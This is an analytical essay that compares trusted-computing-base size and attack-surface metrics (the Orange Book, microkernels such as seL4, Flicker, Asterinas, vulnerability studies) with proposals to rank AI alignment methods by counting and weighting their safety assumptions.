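# Trusted computing base size and attack-surface metrics as models for counting the assumptions of AI alignment methods

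## What do security engineers count, and who wants to count assumptions in alignment?

Security engineers commonly measure how exposed a system is by the size of its trusted computing base (TCB) and by its attack surface. The TCB is everything in a system whose failure could break a stated security property. Engineers usually give its size in source lines of code (SLOC). The attack surface is the parts of a system that an attacker can use to send data in or get data out. Engineers describe it by its entry points, the pieces of code that receive data from outside, and its exit points, the pieces that send data out. Most of the appeal of both measures is that engineers can use them without anyone having found a flaw.

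AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and an alignment method is a technique for doing so. Nobody can list in advance all the ways such a method might fail, so some writers have suggested judging each method as security engineers judge systems, by how much one must take on trust to rely on it. A safety argument is the chain of reasoning from evidence to the claim that a system is safe, and its assumptions are the claims it needs but does not establish. Every safety argument has some. These writers suggest that an argument with fewer assumptions, or better-supported ones, deserves more confidence.

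### Trusted and trustworthy

A security property states something that must always hold in a system, or something that must never happen. Much early work on these properties came from the military and was about protecting secrets. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a report for the US defence research contractor MITRE, describes two rules from a model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula. A program may read a file only if the program's security level is at least as high as the file's. It may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as its own. The writing rule stops a program from copying secret text, by accident or by design, into a file that people with a lower clearance can open.

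A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break a property like this. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975) explained that ordinary users do not try improper ways of getting at data, so a mistake that opens one goes unnoticed in normal use. Finding such mistakes requires reading the software line by line and examining the hardware, which only works on a small design. Their first principle, "economy of mechanism", is therefore to keep the design as simple and small as possible. They based it on experience rather than theory. Experience was the best guide available, since no complete method existed for building a large system without security flaws, and attempts to break into many general-purpose systems had all succeeded.

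Engineers call a component trusted if a security property depends on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. In this sense, a patient trusts her doctor with her medical records even if she thinks he is a gossip, because he holds the records and could leak them. *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008) links the usage to the armed forces, which relied on certain computers for critical operations and wanted an evaluation process to establish that this reliance was justified. Engineers want a small TCB so that fewer components are trusted, in the hope of showing that those that remain are trustworthy.

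### The reference monitor and the Orange Book

The idea of a small trusted core goes back to a planning study that James P. Anderson's company produced for the US Air Force in October 1972. It introduced the reference monitor, an abstract machine that stands between programs and data and decides whether to allow each access. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which everyone calls the Orange Book and which replaced a first version of 1983, took over Anderson's three requirements for a mechanism that implements it:

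- It checks every access.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete.

Of the three requirements in that list, small size is the only one that does not itself protect data. It is there to help the people who must decide whether to rely on the mechanism. A huge, tangled mechanism could in principle check every access and resist tampering perfectly, but nobody could know that it did.

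Nibaldi defined a TCB as all the access control mechanisms for an operating system. The Department of Defense widened this to all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware as well as software, that together enforce a security policy. It also told designers to build the TCB so that nothing outside it needs to be trusted. This instruction matters more than the formal definition because it provides a test of where the TCB's boundary should be. If a component outside the boundary could break the policy by failing, the boundary is in the wrong place.

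The department used the broad term because it also wanted to grade the many commercial systems whose access-checking code was too large or complex to meet the size requirement. So a TCB can be a security kernel, which is a core that implements the reference monitor, or the whole operating system. Later designers made the TCB much smaller with microkernels, which are operating-system cores that provide only a few basic functions.

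Nibaldi argued that because the TCB contains every mechanism that bears on security, a proof that it enforces the policy is enough to show that the whole system does, however bad the rest of the software may be. Separating the TCB from the rest of the system therefore makes the effort of checking scale with the size of the TCB rather than the whole system. Nibaldi told designers to leave out any operation not strictly related to security and to use the hardware's protection features as fully as possible. Designers might still put other software inside the TCB to make the system faster, but Nibaldi's report discouraged this.

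The Orange Book built this advice into a grading scheme, with classes running from D, for systems that failed to qualify for anything better, up to A1. The size requirement takes effect at B3, the class just below the top. Developers of a B3 system had to put significant engineering into "minimizing the complexity of the TCB" and into excluding modules that were not critical to protection. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) summarises the class as "highly resistant to penetration". A1 adds no further features but requires a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification, which is a precise statement of what the system is supposed to do. The developers had to show that the specification agreed with the model, using formal techniques where tools existed, but needed only an informal argument that the code agreed with the specification. Formal verification,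 in the sense now usual, replaces that informal argument with a machine-checked proof that a system meets its specification.

The B3 wording sets no maximum number of lines. The rationale behind it is only that confidence gets harder to justify as the amount of code in the TCB grows, and it includes no figures on flaws in large and small systems. That argument is sensible, but it concerns what reviewers can check. Showing whether small systems are broken into less often would require data.

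### Trusted for what?

A system's TCB depends on which property it is supposed to guarantee. For example, a program might encrypt files before passing them to the disk driver. If the property is that outsiders never read the files, engineers can leave the driver out of the TCB, even if it is faulty or malicious. But the driver is in the TCB if the property is that the owner can always get the files back, since it could delete them. Any figure for the size of a TCB is therefore incomplete without the property.

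Nibaldi's report lists four example policies that one might design a TCB around, two concerned with who sees information and two with who may change it. It notes that none of them specifically addresses denial of service, where an attacker stops legitimate users from using the system. The Orange Book was narrower in practice. The National Research Council complained that it emphasised control of disclosure to a degree that seemed excessive to many commercial users, paid too little attention to the integrity of information, and had little to offer on networks. A high grade was therefore less informative for a bank than for an army.

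The count also omits some of what a system relies on. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a TCB can enforce its policy only if administrators enter the right parameters, such as each user's clearance. Even a perfect TCB fails if an administrator enters the wrong clearance, and a count of source lines does not include this reliance on administrators. Nibaldi's specification likewise leaves out physical security and the vetting of staff.

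Assumptions therefore mattered from the start, alongside the code. The computer scientist Butler Lampson made this explicit for the boundaries inside a system. Paraphrasing an earlier author, he described the interface between two programs as the set of assumptions that each programmer must make about the other program to show that his own is correct. He added that these assumptions too often turn out to be misconceptions. If a boundary is understood this way, counting its assumptions is a natural extension of counting the lines of code behind it.

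### Hiding a password, and not having one to hide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took roughly that step for alignment in 2017. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, published by MIRI, is a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional whose views are largely Yudkowsky's.

Coral begins with why security differs from ordinary debugging. Suppose a system takes one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Random inputs at a billion per second would take something like 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one, so in practice they would never reveal the flaw. An intelligent attacker who understands the system may find one anyway. Coral attributes the danger to search, correcting Amber's natural assumption that it comes from having an enemy.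 Anything that selects strongly for unusual states will find states that the designer never imagined, whether or not it is hostile to the designer. This point carries over to AI, where the worry is that a capable optimizer will search well enough to find the rare conditions under which a safeguard fails.

The main example is a file of passwords. The simplest way for a computer to check a user's password is to keep a list, but an attacker who reads the list can log in as anybody. A programmer with what Coral calls "ordinary paranoia" imagines that attack and blocks it by storing the file in a specially protected part of the disk. Amber suggests also encrypting the file and hiding the key in a different place, guarded by different code, so that the attacker has to steal both the file and the key.

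Coral asks why she should stop at two. One could encrypt the key, hide the key to that key, and so on, until there were seven keys in seven places. Amber feels that this is silly but cannot explain why. Coral explains that the chance of obtaining the seventh key is not independent of the chance of obtaining the others. Suppose an attacker has one chance in ten of finding any given key. If the finds were independent, the chance of getting all seven would be one in ten million. But suppose there is also one chance in twenty of a bug that lets the attacker read the raw disk, bypassing all the special code. Then the chance of getting all seven keys is at least one in twenty, and an eighth key would not change that. A common cause is a single event, like this bug, that makes several safeguards fail together. Adding keys can even make the problem worse, because every new hiding place needs new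 code, and the bug may well be in the code that hides the fourth key.

Saltzer and Schroeder did recommend mechanisms that need two keys, a principle they credited to Roger Needham, giving the example of bank safe-deposit boxes. But they required that the keys could be physically separated and entrusted to different programs, organisations or people, so that no single accident or breach of trust would be enough to defeat the mechanism. Amber doesn't meet this condition, because its keys are all on one disk in one computer.

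Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the whole file still has nothing that the login screen will accept. If the passwords were encrypted instead, the computer would have to decrypt one every time somebody logged in, and an attacker would only need to trick it into decrypting them.

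Coral says hashing has "eliminated the need for an assumption", namely that nobody can read the file. It has, but it also introduced the assumption that nobody can reverse the hash, and Coral herself allows that the hash may be "secretly broken". If we only count assumptions, one has replaced another. The hash is still clearly better, but this favourite example of the benefit of fewer assumptions depends a good deal on the quality of the new one. That is partly because people have spent years trying to break standard hash functions, while the special filesystem code has probably had very little such attention.

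### The advice and its limits

The general lesson of the MIRI dialogue is that a system's security depends on a story about why it is safe, and that the story should rely on "as few assumptions as possible". Coral quotes a saying that the only gear that never fails is one designed out of the machine.

Yudkowsky then leaves the dialogue to apply this to AI. He had been discussing how to measure the rate at which an AI system improves itself, so that it would not improve too much overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought such rapid improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the job should not involve guessing the speed. The system could suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, and the design would then be safe at any speed, provided that it works as intended. Similarly, he would let a system use only the methods that an operator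 has approved, so that safety does not depend on an operator being awake and quick enough to forbid the bad ones. Saltzer and Schroeder called this second idea "fail-safe defaults" and traced it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

Coral attaches several limits to her advice that are easy to lose when people repeat it. She says "it's better to use two true assumptions than one false assumption". She also values fallbacks. Having hashed the passwords, she would still stop attackers from reading the file, in case the hash fails. She would also salt the hashes, mixing random data into each password before hashing it, to make weak passwords harder to guess from the file. Such safeguards are worthwhile as long as they do not make the system harder to understand or open new ways into it, but they do not replace one main defence that ought to hold by itself. Coral imagines an amateur who applies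 twenty home-made codes in sequence, reasoning that surely not all of them are breakable. An intern at the US National Security Agency breaks the result by the end of the afternoon.

Coral's one piece of practical advice, which she calls "screwy" and does not expect to work, is to write down the safety story, check whether it includes all the empirical assumptions, and then ask whether you believe them. Amber offers the assumption that the login system works to keep out attackers. Coral rejects it because it restates the goal, whereas an assumption should be a neutral statement of fact about the world that doesn't mention parts succeeding or failing. Allowing assumptions like Amber's would also make any list short, since every method can be reduced to the single assumption that it works.

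### From advice to a table

Yudkowsky gave no procedure for comparing one method with another. The closest thing to one is in a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum that covers AI risk among other topics. The comment appears under Quinn's *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*, posted on 16 February 2023. Quinn had spent four years working with proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, and had come to think that formal proof was a poor basis for an alignment strategy. A proof can show that software matches its specification, but Quinn thought that the gap between the specification and the world does more damage, and that a proof does not narrow it.

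A reader, fvncc, who disclaimed any expertise, asked whether one could at least formalise current alignment proposals, with the assumptions they implicitly make, in a proof assistant. One respondent objected to the word "implicitly", because formalisation begins once somebody has stated the assumptions as premises, and in a young field much of the work is stating them. The respondent added that formal methods take their premises as given.

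fvncc accepted that proofs about real-world alignment were mostly out of reach and made a more modest proposal. Make a table with alignment approaches as rows and assumptions as columns, and mark which assumptions each approach needs. Then rank the approaches by "how grounded the necessary subset of assumptions are (in aggregate)". Researchers would make progress by replacing broad assumptions with better-grounded ones. The example of a broad assumption was that pure self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, does not produce strategic behaviour. fvncc thought this almost certainly unjustifiable in the real world, but a good place to start reasoning about other schemes. In a later comment fvncc said that none of this would necessarily need a proof assistant, and that the main argument for each approach in ordinary language might do.

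fvncc's ranking depends on how well grounded the assumptions are, so the method with the fewest assumptions does not necessarily rank first. The ranking needs a weight for each assumption, whereas a plain count treats them all as equal. It also needs a rule for combining the weights, which "in aggregate" does not specify. The obvious candidate is to estimate the probability that each assumption is true and multiply the probabilities. Two assumptions at 99% each then give about 98%, well above a single assumption at 60%, which is in line with Coral's remark about true and false assumptions. But multiplying is correct only if the assumptions fail independently, and Amber's seven keys show how wrong the result can be when they don't.

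Two arguments can be compared without weighting their assumptions or treating them as independent in one case, called set inclusion, where one argument relies on everything the other relies on and more. The argument with the shorter list is then at least as likely to have all its assumptions true, whatever their probabilities and however they depend on each other. How often two real alignment methods are related this way is a separate question.

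Gunnar Zarncke's *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* (2026) contains a large table of a similar kind, which sets research agendas against open problems. Zarncke tries to reduce each problem to a proposition that is either true or false. Many of these propositions appear in code for the proof assistant Lean as axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. For debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, the code proves that a small finite version reaches the truth if the judge is correct. It also includes an example in which the judge makes one mistake and the debate certifies a false claim. A proposal to use debate therefore needs a further assumption about the judge's integrity.

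The cells of Zarncke's table record what kind of evidence each agenda has produced on each problem, such as theory or simulation, but not which assumptions a method needs. Zarncke does not rank the rows, and he warns that his own agenda appears to cover every column because he knows his own work best, which would be a serious problem in a table that did rank them. Checking the reasoning in Lean did not settle whether anyone had written down the right assumptions. One commenter who read the Lean code found the debate result trivial, because it showed only that a wrong judge can give a wrong verdict, and doubted that the method was producing meaningful propositions. Zarncke conceded much of this but maintained that the example was enough to refute the claim that debate certifies truth unconditionally.

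The 2023 thread already used security vocabulary. Replying to an engineer who worked on software for autonomous cars, Quinn recommended thinking of an AI system's learned components as an attack surface and shrinking it where possible. The comparison is natural, and it gives the idea of ranking alignment methods some of the credibility of an older engineering discipline. Do the security metrics give this idea any support?

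## How is a trusted computing base made smaller, and how is its size measured?

Engineers usually shrink a TCB by rearranging the system so that some of its code can fail without breaking the security property, rather than by deleting that code. They can move services out of the operating system's privileged core, wrap a component so that it never handles sensitive data, or run the sensitive code in isolation. Each of these methods removes some code from the TCB but adds other code or hardware to it.

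### Moving services out of the kernel

Processors have a privileged mode, in which code can read and change any memory and control any device, and a user mode, in which code can do only what the privileged code allows. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in privileged mode. Linux and Windows have monolithic kernels, which contain most of the system's services. A microkernel leaves those services to ordinary programs, called servers, that run in user mode. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) compares how the two designs handle an application's request for a service, such as reading a file.

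In a monolithic system, an application requests access to a file by executing a special instruction that switches the processor into privileged mode and starts the kernel's handler. The handler passes the request to the file system, which calls the disk driver, both also in the kernel. The processor then switches back to user mode and the application continues, so the whole request needs two mode switches. But everything in the kernel can bypass security, so a flaw in any part of it, even the driver for an unrelated device, could expose the file.

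In a microkernel system, the same request takes four steps:

1. The application asks the kernel to send a message to the file server, which switches the processor into privileged mode.
2. The kernel changes from the application's memory to the file server's (a context switch) and returns to user mode.
3. The file server does the work and asks the kernel to send its reply, which is another switch into privileged mode.
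4. The kernel changes back to the application's memory and returns to user mode.

That makes four mode switches and two context switches. If the file server needs data from the disk, it has to send a message to the disk driver, which is also a server, and this requires the same switches again. Slow messages were a serious problem for the microkernels of the 1980s. Since then, the L4 family of microkernels has cut the round trip to about 500–800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond and far less than the time a typical service takes to do its work.

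The network code and drivers are no longer in the TCB of any application that does not use them. The file server stays in the TCB of an application that stores readable files with it, but an attacker who takes it over gets only the file server's permissions, not control of the whole machine. The TCB gains the kernel's message-passing code and the program that hands out permissions at startup.

Moving services out of the kernel makes it much smaller. Biggs and colleagues give 26 million lines for Linux, against 6,000 for the original L4 kernel and 9,000 for its descendant seL4 some twenty years later. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the kernel at 10,000–12,000 lines and attributes its small size to a strict rule that it should include nothing that could run in user mode. The services can also be made smaller. In LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, the driver for one Ethernet controller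 has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775.

### Wrapping an untrusted component

An application can also stop relying on a service it still uses. A program that encrypts files before giving them to the disk driver does this, and Biggs and colleagues describe the equivalent for networks. If an application encrypts and signs everything it sends, a compromised network stack (the code that implements the internet protocols) can still drop the packets, but it can't read them or alter them unnoticed. The stack is then no longer part of the TCB for confidentiality and integrity, but it is still part of the TCB for availability.

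The code that does the encrypting is called a wrapper, and both it and its keys become part of the TCB. TU Dresden's *Security Architectures* lists trusted wrappers among the basic concepts of Nizza, a design that runs an application, such as a banking program, beside a complete legacy operating system on one microkernel. Wrappers let the application use the legacy system's drivers and file systems without exposing its secrets to them.

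Wrappers tend to need more than encryption, though. *Flicker* (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a password database on untrusted storage. A user changes her password because somebody has published the old one. An attacker can't read or alter the new database, but can return the previous version, which is also correctly encrypted, and then log in with the published password. To prevent this, the program needs a counter that the attacker can't change. The program increases the counter at every save, stores its value inside the encrypted data, and on loading rejects any data whose stored value doesn't match the counter. The counter is then part of the TCB as well.

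A wrapper is also useless if the component it wraps can read the application's memory. The two must be kept apart but still be able to exchange messages. This is why the smallest kernel does not always give the smallest TCB. A kernel that only isolates programs may be smaller than one that also passes messages between them, but without messages, untrusted components are hard to use, and trusted code then has to do their work.

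### Running only the sensitive code

Flicker, built by McCune and colleagues, goes furthest in shrinking the trusted computing base. It leaves an ordinary operating system in place and briefly pauses it whenever an application needs to run sensitive code, such as a password check.

The untrusted operating system loads the sensitive code into memory, saves its own state, and executes an instruction that AMD had recently added to its processors (Intel had a similar one). Before starting the code, the processor blocks devices from accessing that memory, turns off interrupts and debugging, and sends the code to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records a hash of it. When the code finishes, Flicker erases the code's secrets from memory and the operating system resumes. Someone elsewhere on the network can request the recorded hash, signed by the TPM, to check exactly which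 code ran.

The TCB still includes the processor, its chipset and the TPM, but no longer includes the operating system, the firmware that starts the machine or any other applications, even if they are malicious. The guarantees again don't cover availability, since a malicious operating system can always turn the machine off. They also don't cover sophisticated hardware attacks such as tapping the connection between processor and memory.

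McCune and colleagues say that an application needs to trust "as few as 250 additional lines of code". The only mandatory module in their list has 94 lines, but it does little more than start the sensitive code and clean up after it. The module for setting up a secure connection to another machine has 292 lines and relies on modules for cryptography (2,262 lines), memory management (657) and using the TPM (1,105 in two parts). With the mandatory module, that comes to 4,410 lines before the programmer has written anything. This is still far fewer than the almost 50,000 lines of Xen, which runs several operating systems on one machine and also needs a privileged operating system of its own.

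By default, the isolated code can access all of the machine's memory, so the operating system has to trust that code, even though the code no longer has to trust the operating system. An optional five-line module fixes this.

### Lines, shares and whose TCB

Source lines are a popular measure because anyone can count them, but someone has to decide which lines to include. In *Asterinas*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2025) are unusually explicit about how they decided.

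Asterinas is an operating-system kernel that can run Linux programs and is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents memory errors such as writing past the end of an array. This protection does not fully cover blocks marked "unsafe", which programmers use for operations the compiler cannot check. A kernel needs some of these blocks to control the hardware, and Asterinas confines them to one small framework. Its file systems, network code and drivers run in privileged mode, as they would in Linux, but are written in safe Rust, so they cannot corrupt the kernel's memory unless the framework is faulty. The compiler isolates these components, as user mode does in a microkernel, but without the overhead of passing messages. The compiler is therefore part of the TCB.

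Peng and colleagues classified code by crate, the unit in which Rust programmers package it. A crate is in the TCB if it contains any unsafe code or if another crate in the TCB depends on it. They then counted only lines that leave something executable in the finished system, because a kernel may use just a few functions from a large library. They compared the result with three other Rust operating systems:

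| System | Total lines | Lines in TCB | Share in TCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterinas | 75,285 | 10,571 | 14.0% |
| Tock | 6,628 | 2,903 | 43.8% |
| Theseus | 70,468 | 43,978 | 62.4% |
| RedLeaf | 25,992 | 17,182 | 66.1% |

Asterinas has by far the lowest share, but Tock, which is for small embedded devices and does far less, has the smallest TCB, at less than a third the size of Asterinas's. A share can also fall without any improvement in security. Adding a million lines of safe Rust to Asterinas would reduce its share to about 1% without changing its TCB. I would use the share to judge how well the designers have confined privilege, and the absolute size to estimate how many flaws the TCB contains.

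Both numbers leave out some of what Asterinas relies on. Peng and colleagues excluded the Rust toolchain and its core libraries because they are trusted, but the Department of Defense's definition would include them for that same reason. They acknowledge that the full TCB includes these, as well as the bootloader, firmware, processor and some devices. The figures also cover only memory safety. Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that memory errors cause 60–70% of the vulnerabilities in system software written in C. Many of the others, such as a missing permission check in a file system, could just as well occur in the 86% of Asterinas outside this TCB.

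The size of a TCB also depends on whose TCB is being measured. *Privilege separation made easy* contrasts two definitions. The first defines the TCB of a particular subsystem as the set of components on which it depends, while the second defines the TCB as the set of positions in the code from which a program can perform a privileged operation, which gives one answer for the whole machine. The difference is small on a monolithic system, because every application depends on the entire kernel, but it can be very large on a microkernel system. In TU Dresden's example, the legacy operating system is in the TCB of a legacy application but not in that of the signing application on the same machine. A single figure quoted for a microkernel system is therefore probably the size of the kernel, which is the least that any application on it must trust.

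The size of a trusted computing base can be measured in lines of code, but *3 key considerations for your trusted compute base* suggests several other measures, including the number of calls that a program makes to the operating system. It warns that reducing one measure may increase another. For example, a designer can offer fewer functions by giving each one more parameters, or make a program smaller by having it load more shared libraries, without necessarily reducing the amount of code that somebody must trust.

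### How many flaws should one expect?

The usual argument for a small TCB is based on a simple model. If code averages d flaws per thousand lines, then n thousand lines contain dn flaws on average. If each line also has the same small, independent chance of a flaw, the chance that the code has no flaws is (1 − d/1000)^(1000n), which is approximately e^(−dn).

Biggs and colleagues cite estimates of d that range from 0.5 in the best case to an average of 6. They use 0.5, although they think kernel code is too complex to be that good. With that figure the model gives:

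| Code | Lines | Expected flaws | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker, mandatory core | 94 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Flicker with a secure connection | 4,410 | 2.2 | 11% |
| A small microkernel | 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Linux | 26 million | 13,000 | practically zero |

Going from 13,000 flaws to 5 is a large improvement, but an attacker may need only one. A TCB could have at most about 1,400 lines for an even chance of having no flaws, or about 20 lines for a 99% chance. At 6 flaws per thousand lines, the limit for an even chance is about 115 lines, which is far smaller than any general-purpose kernel.

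The model is crude, and its errors don't all go in the same direction. The figure of 13,000 overstates the danger to any one computer, because about 70% of Linux consists of drivers, most of them for hardware the computer doesn't have, and because many flaws are useless to an attacker. But the density of flaws also probably varies. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, jokingly defines a microkernel as the "black gunk" left when you pull out all the easy bits. If that is right, each line of a microkernel is likelier to be wrong than a typical line of the kernel it replaces.

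Independence is also doubtful, because flaws come in clusters. Suppose one team in ten writes flawless code, and the others make enough mistakes to bring the average to 0.5 flaws per thousand lines. The expected number of flaws in 10,000 lines is still 5, but the chance of none rises from under 1% to about 10%. A 10% chance is still too low to justify trusting a kernel, unless one can tell that a flawless team wrote it.

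Small kernels still have flaws. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems based on microkernels. Peng and colleagues built a tool to test the trusted framework of Asterinas and found several errors in the framework, including one that let two operations change the same data at once. They fixed these errors, but a test can only find errors in the cases it runs. Whether small size at least prevents serious vulnerabilities is an empirical question.

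### What a small TCB makes affordable

The larger benefit of a small TCB is that somebody may be able to prove it correct. For seL4, the first proof that 8,500 lines of C code match their specification took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and about 200,000 lines of proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, put the cost below that of full high-assurance certification but at about five times that of good conventional engineering. (The proof has assumptions of its own, about the hardware for instance.)

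Heiser explains that size matters because verification effort grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) provides the evidence. It analysed 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects, and found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Earlier work by the same group had indicated that effort is proportional to proof length. Intuitively, proving that a piece of code preserves some condition requires considering all the other code that could disturb it, and a larger system has both more conditions and more code to check each one against.

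The number of source lines matters only indirectly, through its correlation with the number of lines of specification (Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, 2013). If the two are proportional, verifying Linux in the same way would take roughly 100 million person-years, since it is about 3,000 times as large as the code in the first seL4 proof. This extrapolation is too crude to take literally, but even if effort grew only in proportion to size, the total would be over 30,000 person-years. Proving all of Linux correct by these methods is out of the question either way, while 11 person-years is within the reach of a research group.

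The quadratic rule is much less reliable for comparing different systems. The microkerneldude post gives sizes for several verified systems, and two of them can be compared with seL4, which has 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 lines of handwritten proof. Scaling down from seL4 by the square of the specification size, the rule predicts about 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, which has 1,700 lines of specification and 24,000 lines of proof. For CertiKOS, which has 1,400 lines of specification, the rule predicts about 13,000 lines of proof, but the actual figure is 95,000. The post warns against reading much into so few systems. It also notes that Matichuk and colleagues studied only proofs that people write by hand with a computer's help, so automated proofs may behave differently.

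The amount of code also doesn't determine how much there is to specify. The post gives the example of a function that sorts a list. If the specification required only that the output be in order and have the right length, a function that ignores the numbers in its input and always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. A full specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. This takes considerably more proof for the same code. Like the TCB itself, the work required depends on which property one wants.

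Dividing a system into modules can reduce the effort of verifying it. If the effort is proportional to S², where S is the size of the specification, then verifying k separate modules of size S/k takes effort proportional to k(S/k)² = S²/k, which is k times less. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications will almost certainly add up to more than the original one, and somebody must also prove that the modules work together. The approach hardly applies to seL4, where almost everything is connected to everything else, but it does apply to the services outside the kernel. Most LionsOS components have fewer than 500 lines, and the kernel keeps them apart, so engineers can verify each one separately. Heiser reports that, based on early attempts, doing this with automated tools looks feasible.

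Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification vastly cheaper, because a language model can keep trying to write a proof while a small checking program rejects every invalid attempt. If so, people could afford to verify much more software, and a TCB would not need to be as small as it does now. How much larger it could be depends on how well it divides into modules. Under the quadratic rule, a hundredfold fall in cost would allow a specification only ten times as long for the same money.

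## Do systems with a smaller trusted base have fewer serious vulnerabilities?

Probably, but the best evidence concerns how much damage a flaw can do, rather than how many flaws there are.

### Critical Linux flaws on an imaginary microkernel

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure how far a microkernel limits that damage, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They took all 115 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that a public catalogue rated critical up to late 2017. A critical vulnerability has a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, meaning it is easy to exploit and does great harm. They then asked what each flaw would do on a system built on seL4 with all of Linux's functions.

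No such system existed, so Biggs and colleagues ran a thought experiment. They imagined a flawless application with a security-critical job that needs the network, stored files and the display. They assumed the worst about each vulnerability, so if an attacker might be able to run arbitrary code according to its description, they assumed the attacker could. Two of them independently put each vulnerability into one of five categories, and the third settled any disagreements. Three vulnerabilities went into the category for those with too little information. The table shows the other 112, with the category for partial protection split in two.

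| Effect on the application | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, on any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the microkernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Same as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

An example from the first row is a bug in a driver for wireless USB devices. A subtraction could give a negative result, and Linux would then copy a large amount of network data over the kernel's memory. On a microkernel, this driver would be a separate program that can do little more than talk to the Wi-Fi server, and the imagined application doesn't use it.

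The flaw in the second row let a malicious app gain the kernel's privileges on some Nexus phones, which mishandled memory that programs may execute but not read. Every kernel has to manage memory, so a microkernel could contain the same mistake, but a proof of correctness would have exposed it.

A flaw in the Linux file system ext4 could reveal every file or crash the kernel. On a microkernel it would affect only the file server, and if the application had encrypted its files, the attacker could only make them unavailable. The paper's text therefore rates this flaw as a threat to availability alone, but its full list also rates it as a threat to confidentiality and integrity. One vulnerability hardly changes the totals, but the discrepancy shows how much a rating depends on what one assumes about the application.

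The last row includes a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needs a connection that also reaches the phone's firmware, and the phone did not check the firmware's signature. An attacker who controlled the driver could replace the firmware and take over the phone before any kernel started.

Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical, including the 43 that would still let an attacker read or alter data. They reason that these 43 would drop below critical because the attacker would no longer control the whole machine, but they did not recalculate the severity scores. This makes the 96% figure less reliable than their finding that 40% would disappear altogether.

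They give an uncertainty of about nine percentage points, roughly the usual margin for 112 independent cases, but these cases were probably not independent. Of the 115 vulnerabilities, 74 have catalogue numbers from 2016 or 2017, and nine of those 74 have consecutive numbers and the same rating, which suggests a batch of related flaws.

A larger problem is that the imaginary system has Linux's flaws but none of its own. A real one would have new servers and new messages between them, and programmers would make mistakes in both. Biggs and colleagues also assume that the application protects itself against faulty services. They call this "clearly a best-case scenario" and accept that most existing applications would not do so. Some of their other choices make the microkernel look worse, such as counting every attack on the display as serious. Heiser helped create seL4, so he has an interest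 in the result, though the paper lists every rating and anyone can dispute them.

The 12 flaws in the second row, 11% of the critical flaws, occurred in work that a kernel can't hand over to other programs. seL4 does that work with about 0.04% as many lines as Linux has in total. The comparison is rough, because Linux uses more code for that work than seL4 does. But the gap is so wide that the lines at the core are probably much more dangerous than average, which fits the "black gunk" joke.

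### Does more code mean more flaws?

Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied the program files (binaries) of Windows Vista, which has over 40 million lines of code. They counted a binary as vulnerable if Microsoft had changed it in a security update after release. The correlation between a binary's total lines and its number of vulnerabilities was 0.281, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Of their measures, only the number of times engineers had edited the binary had a stronger correlation, at 0.292. The correlation for the number of engineers who had worked on it and then left the company was 0.270. These are all small effects by the usual convention, and a model that combined all the measures found only about one in five of the vulnerable binaries.

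This low correlation is weaker evidence against counting lines than it looks, because few binaries had any known vulnerability and almost all of them tied at zero. Even if every vulnerable binary had exactly one vulnerability and was larger than every other binary, the correlation would be √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of binaries that were vulnerable. If p is 5%, that is only 0.38.

Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) ran a fairer test in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, using the Firefox browser and a version of the Linux kernel, each with more than two million lines. In both, the vulnerable files tended to be bigger. A model based on size and complexity flagged 76–86% of the vulnerable files in Firefox, but the flagged files were so big that they contained 74–85% of all the lines. Compared with picking files at random, the model would have saved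 an inspector at most 7% of the reading, and in the worst case would have added 3%. For Linux the saving was also 7%.

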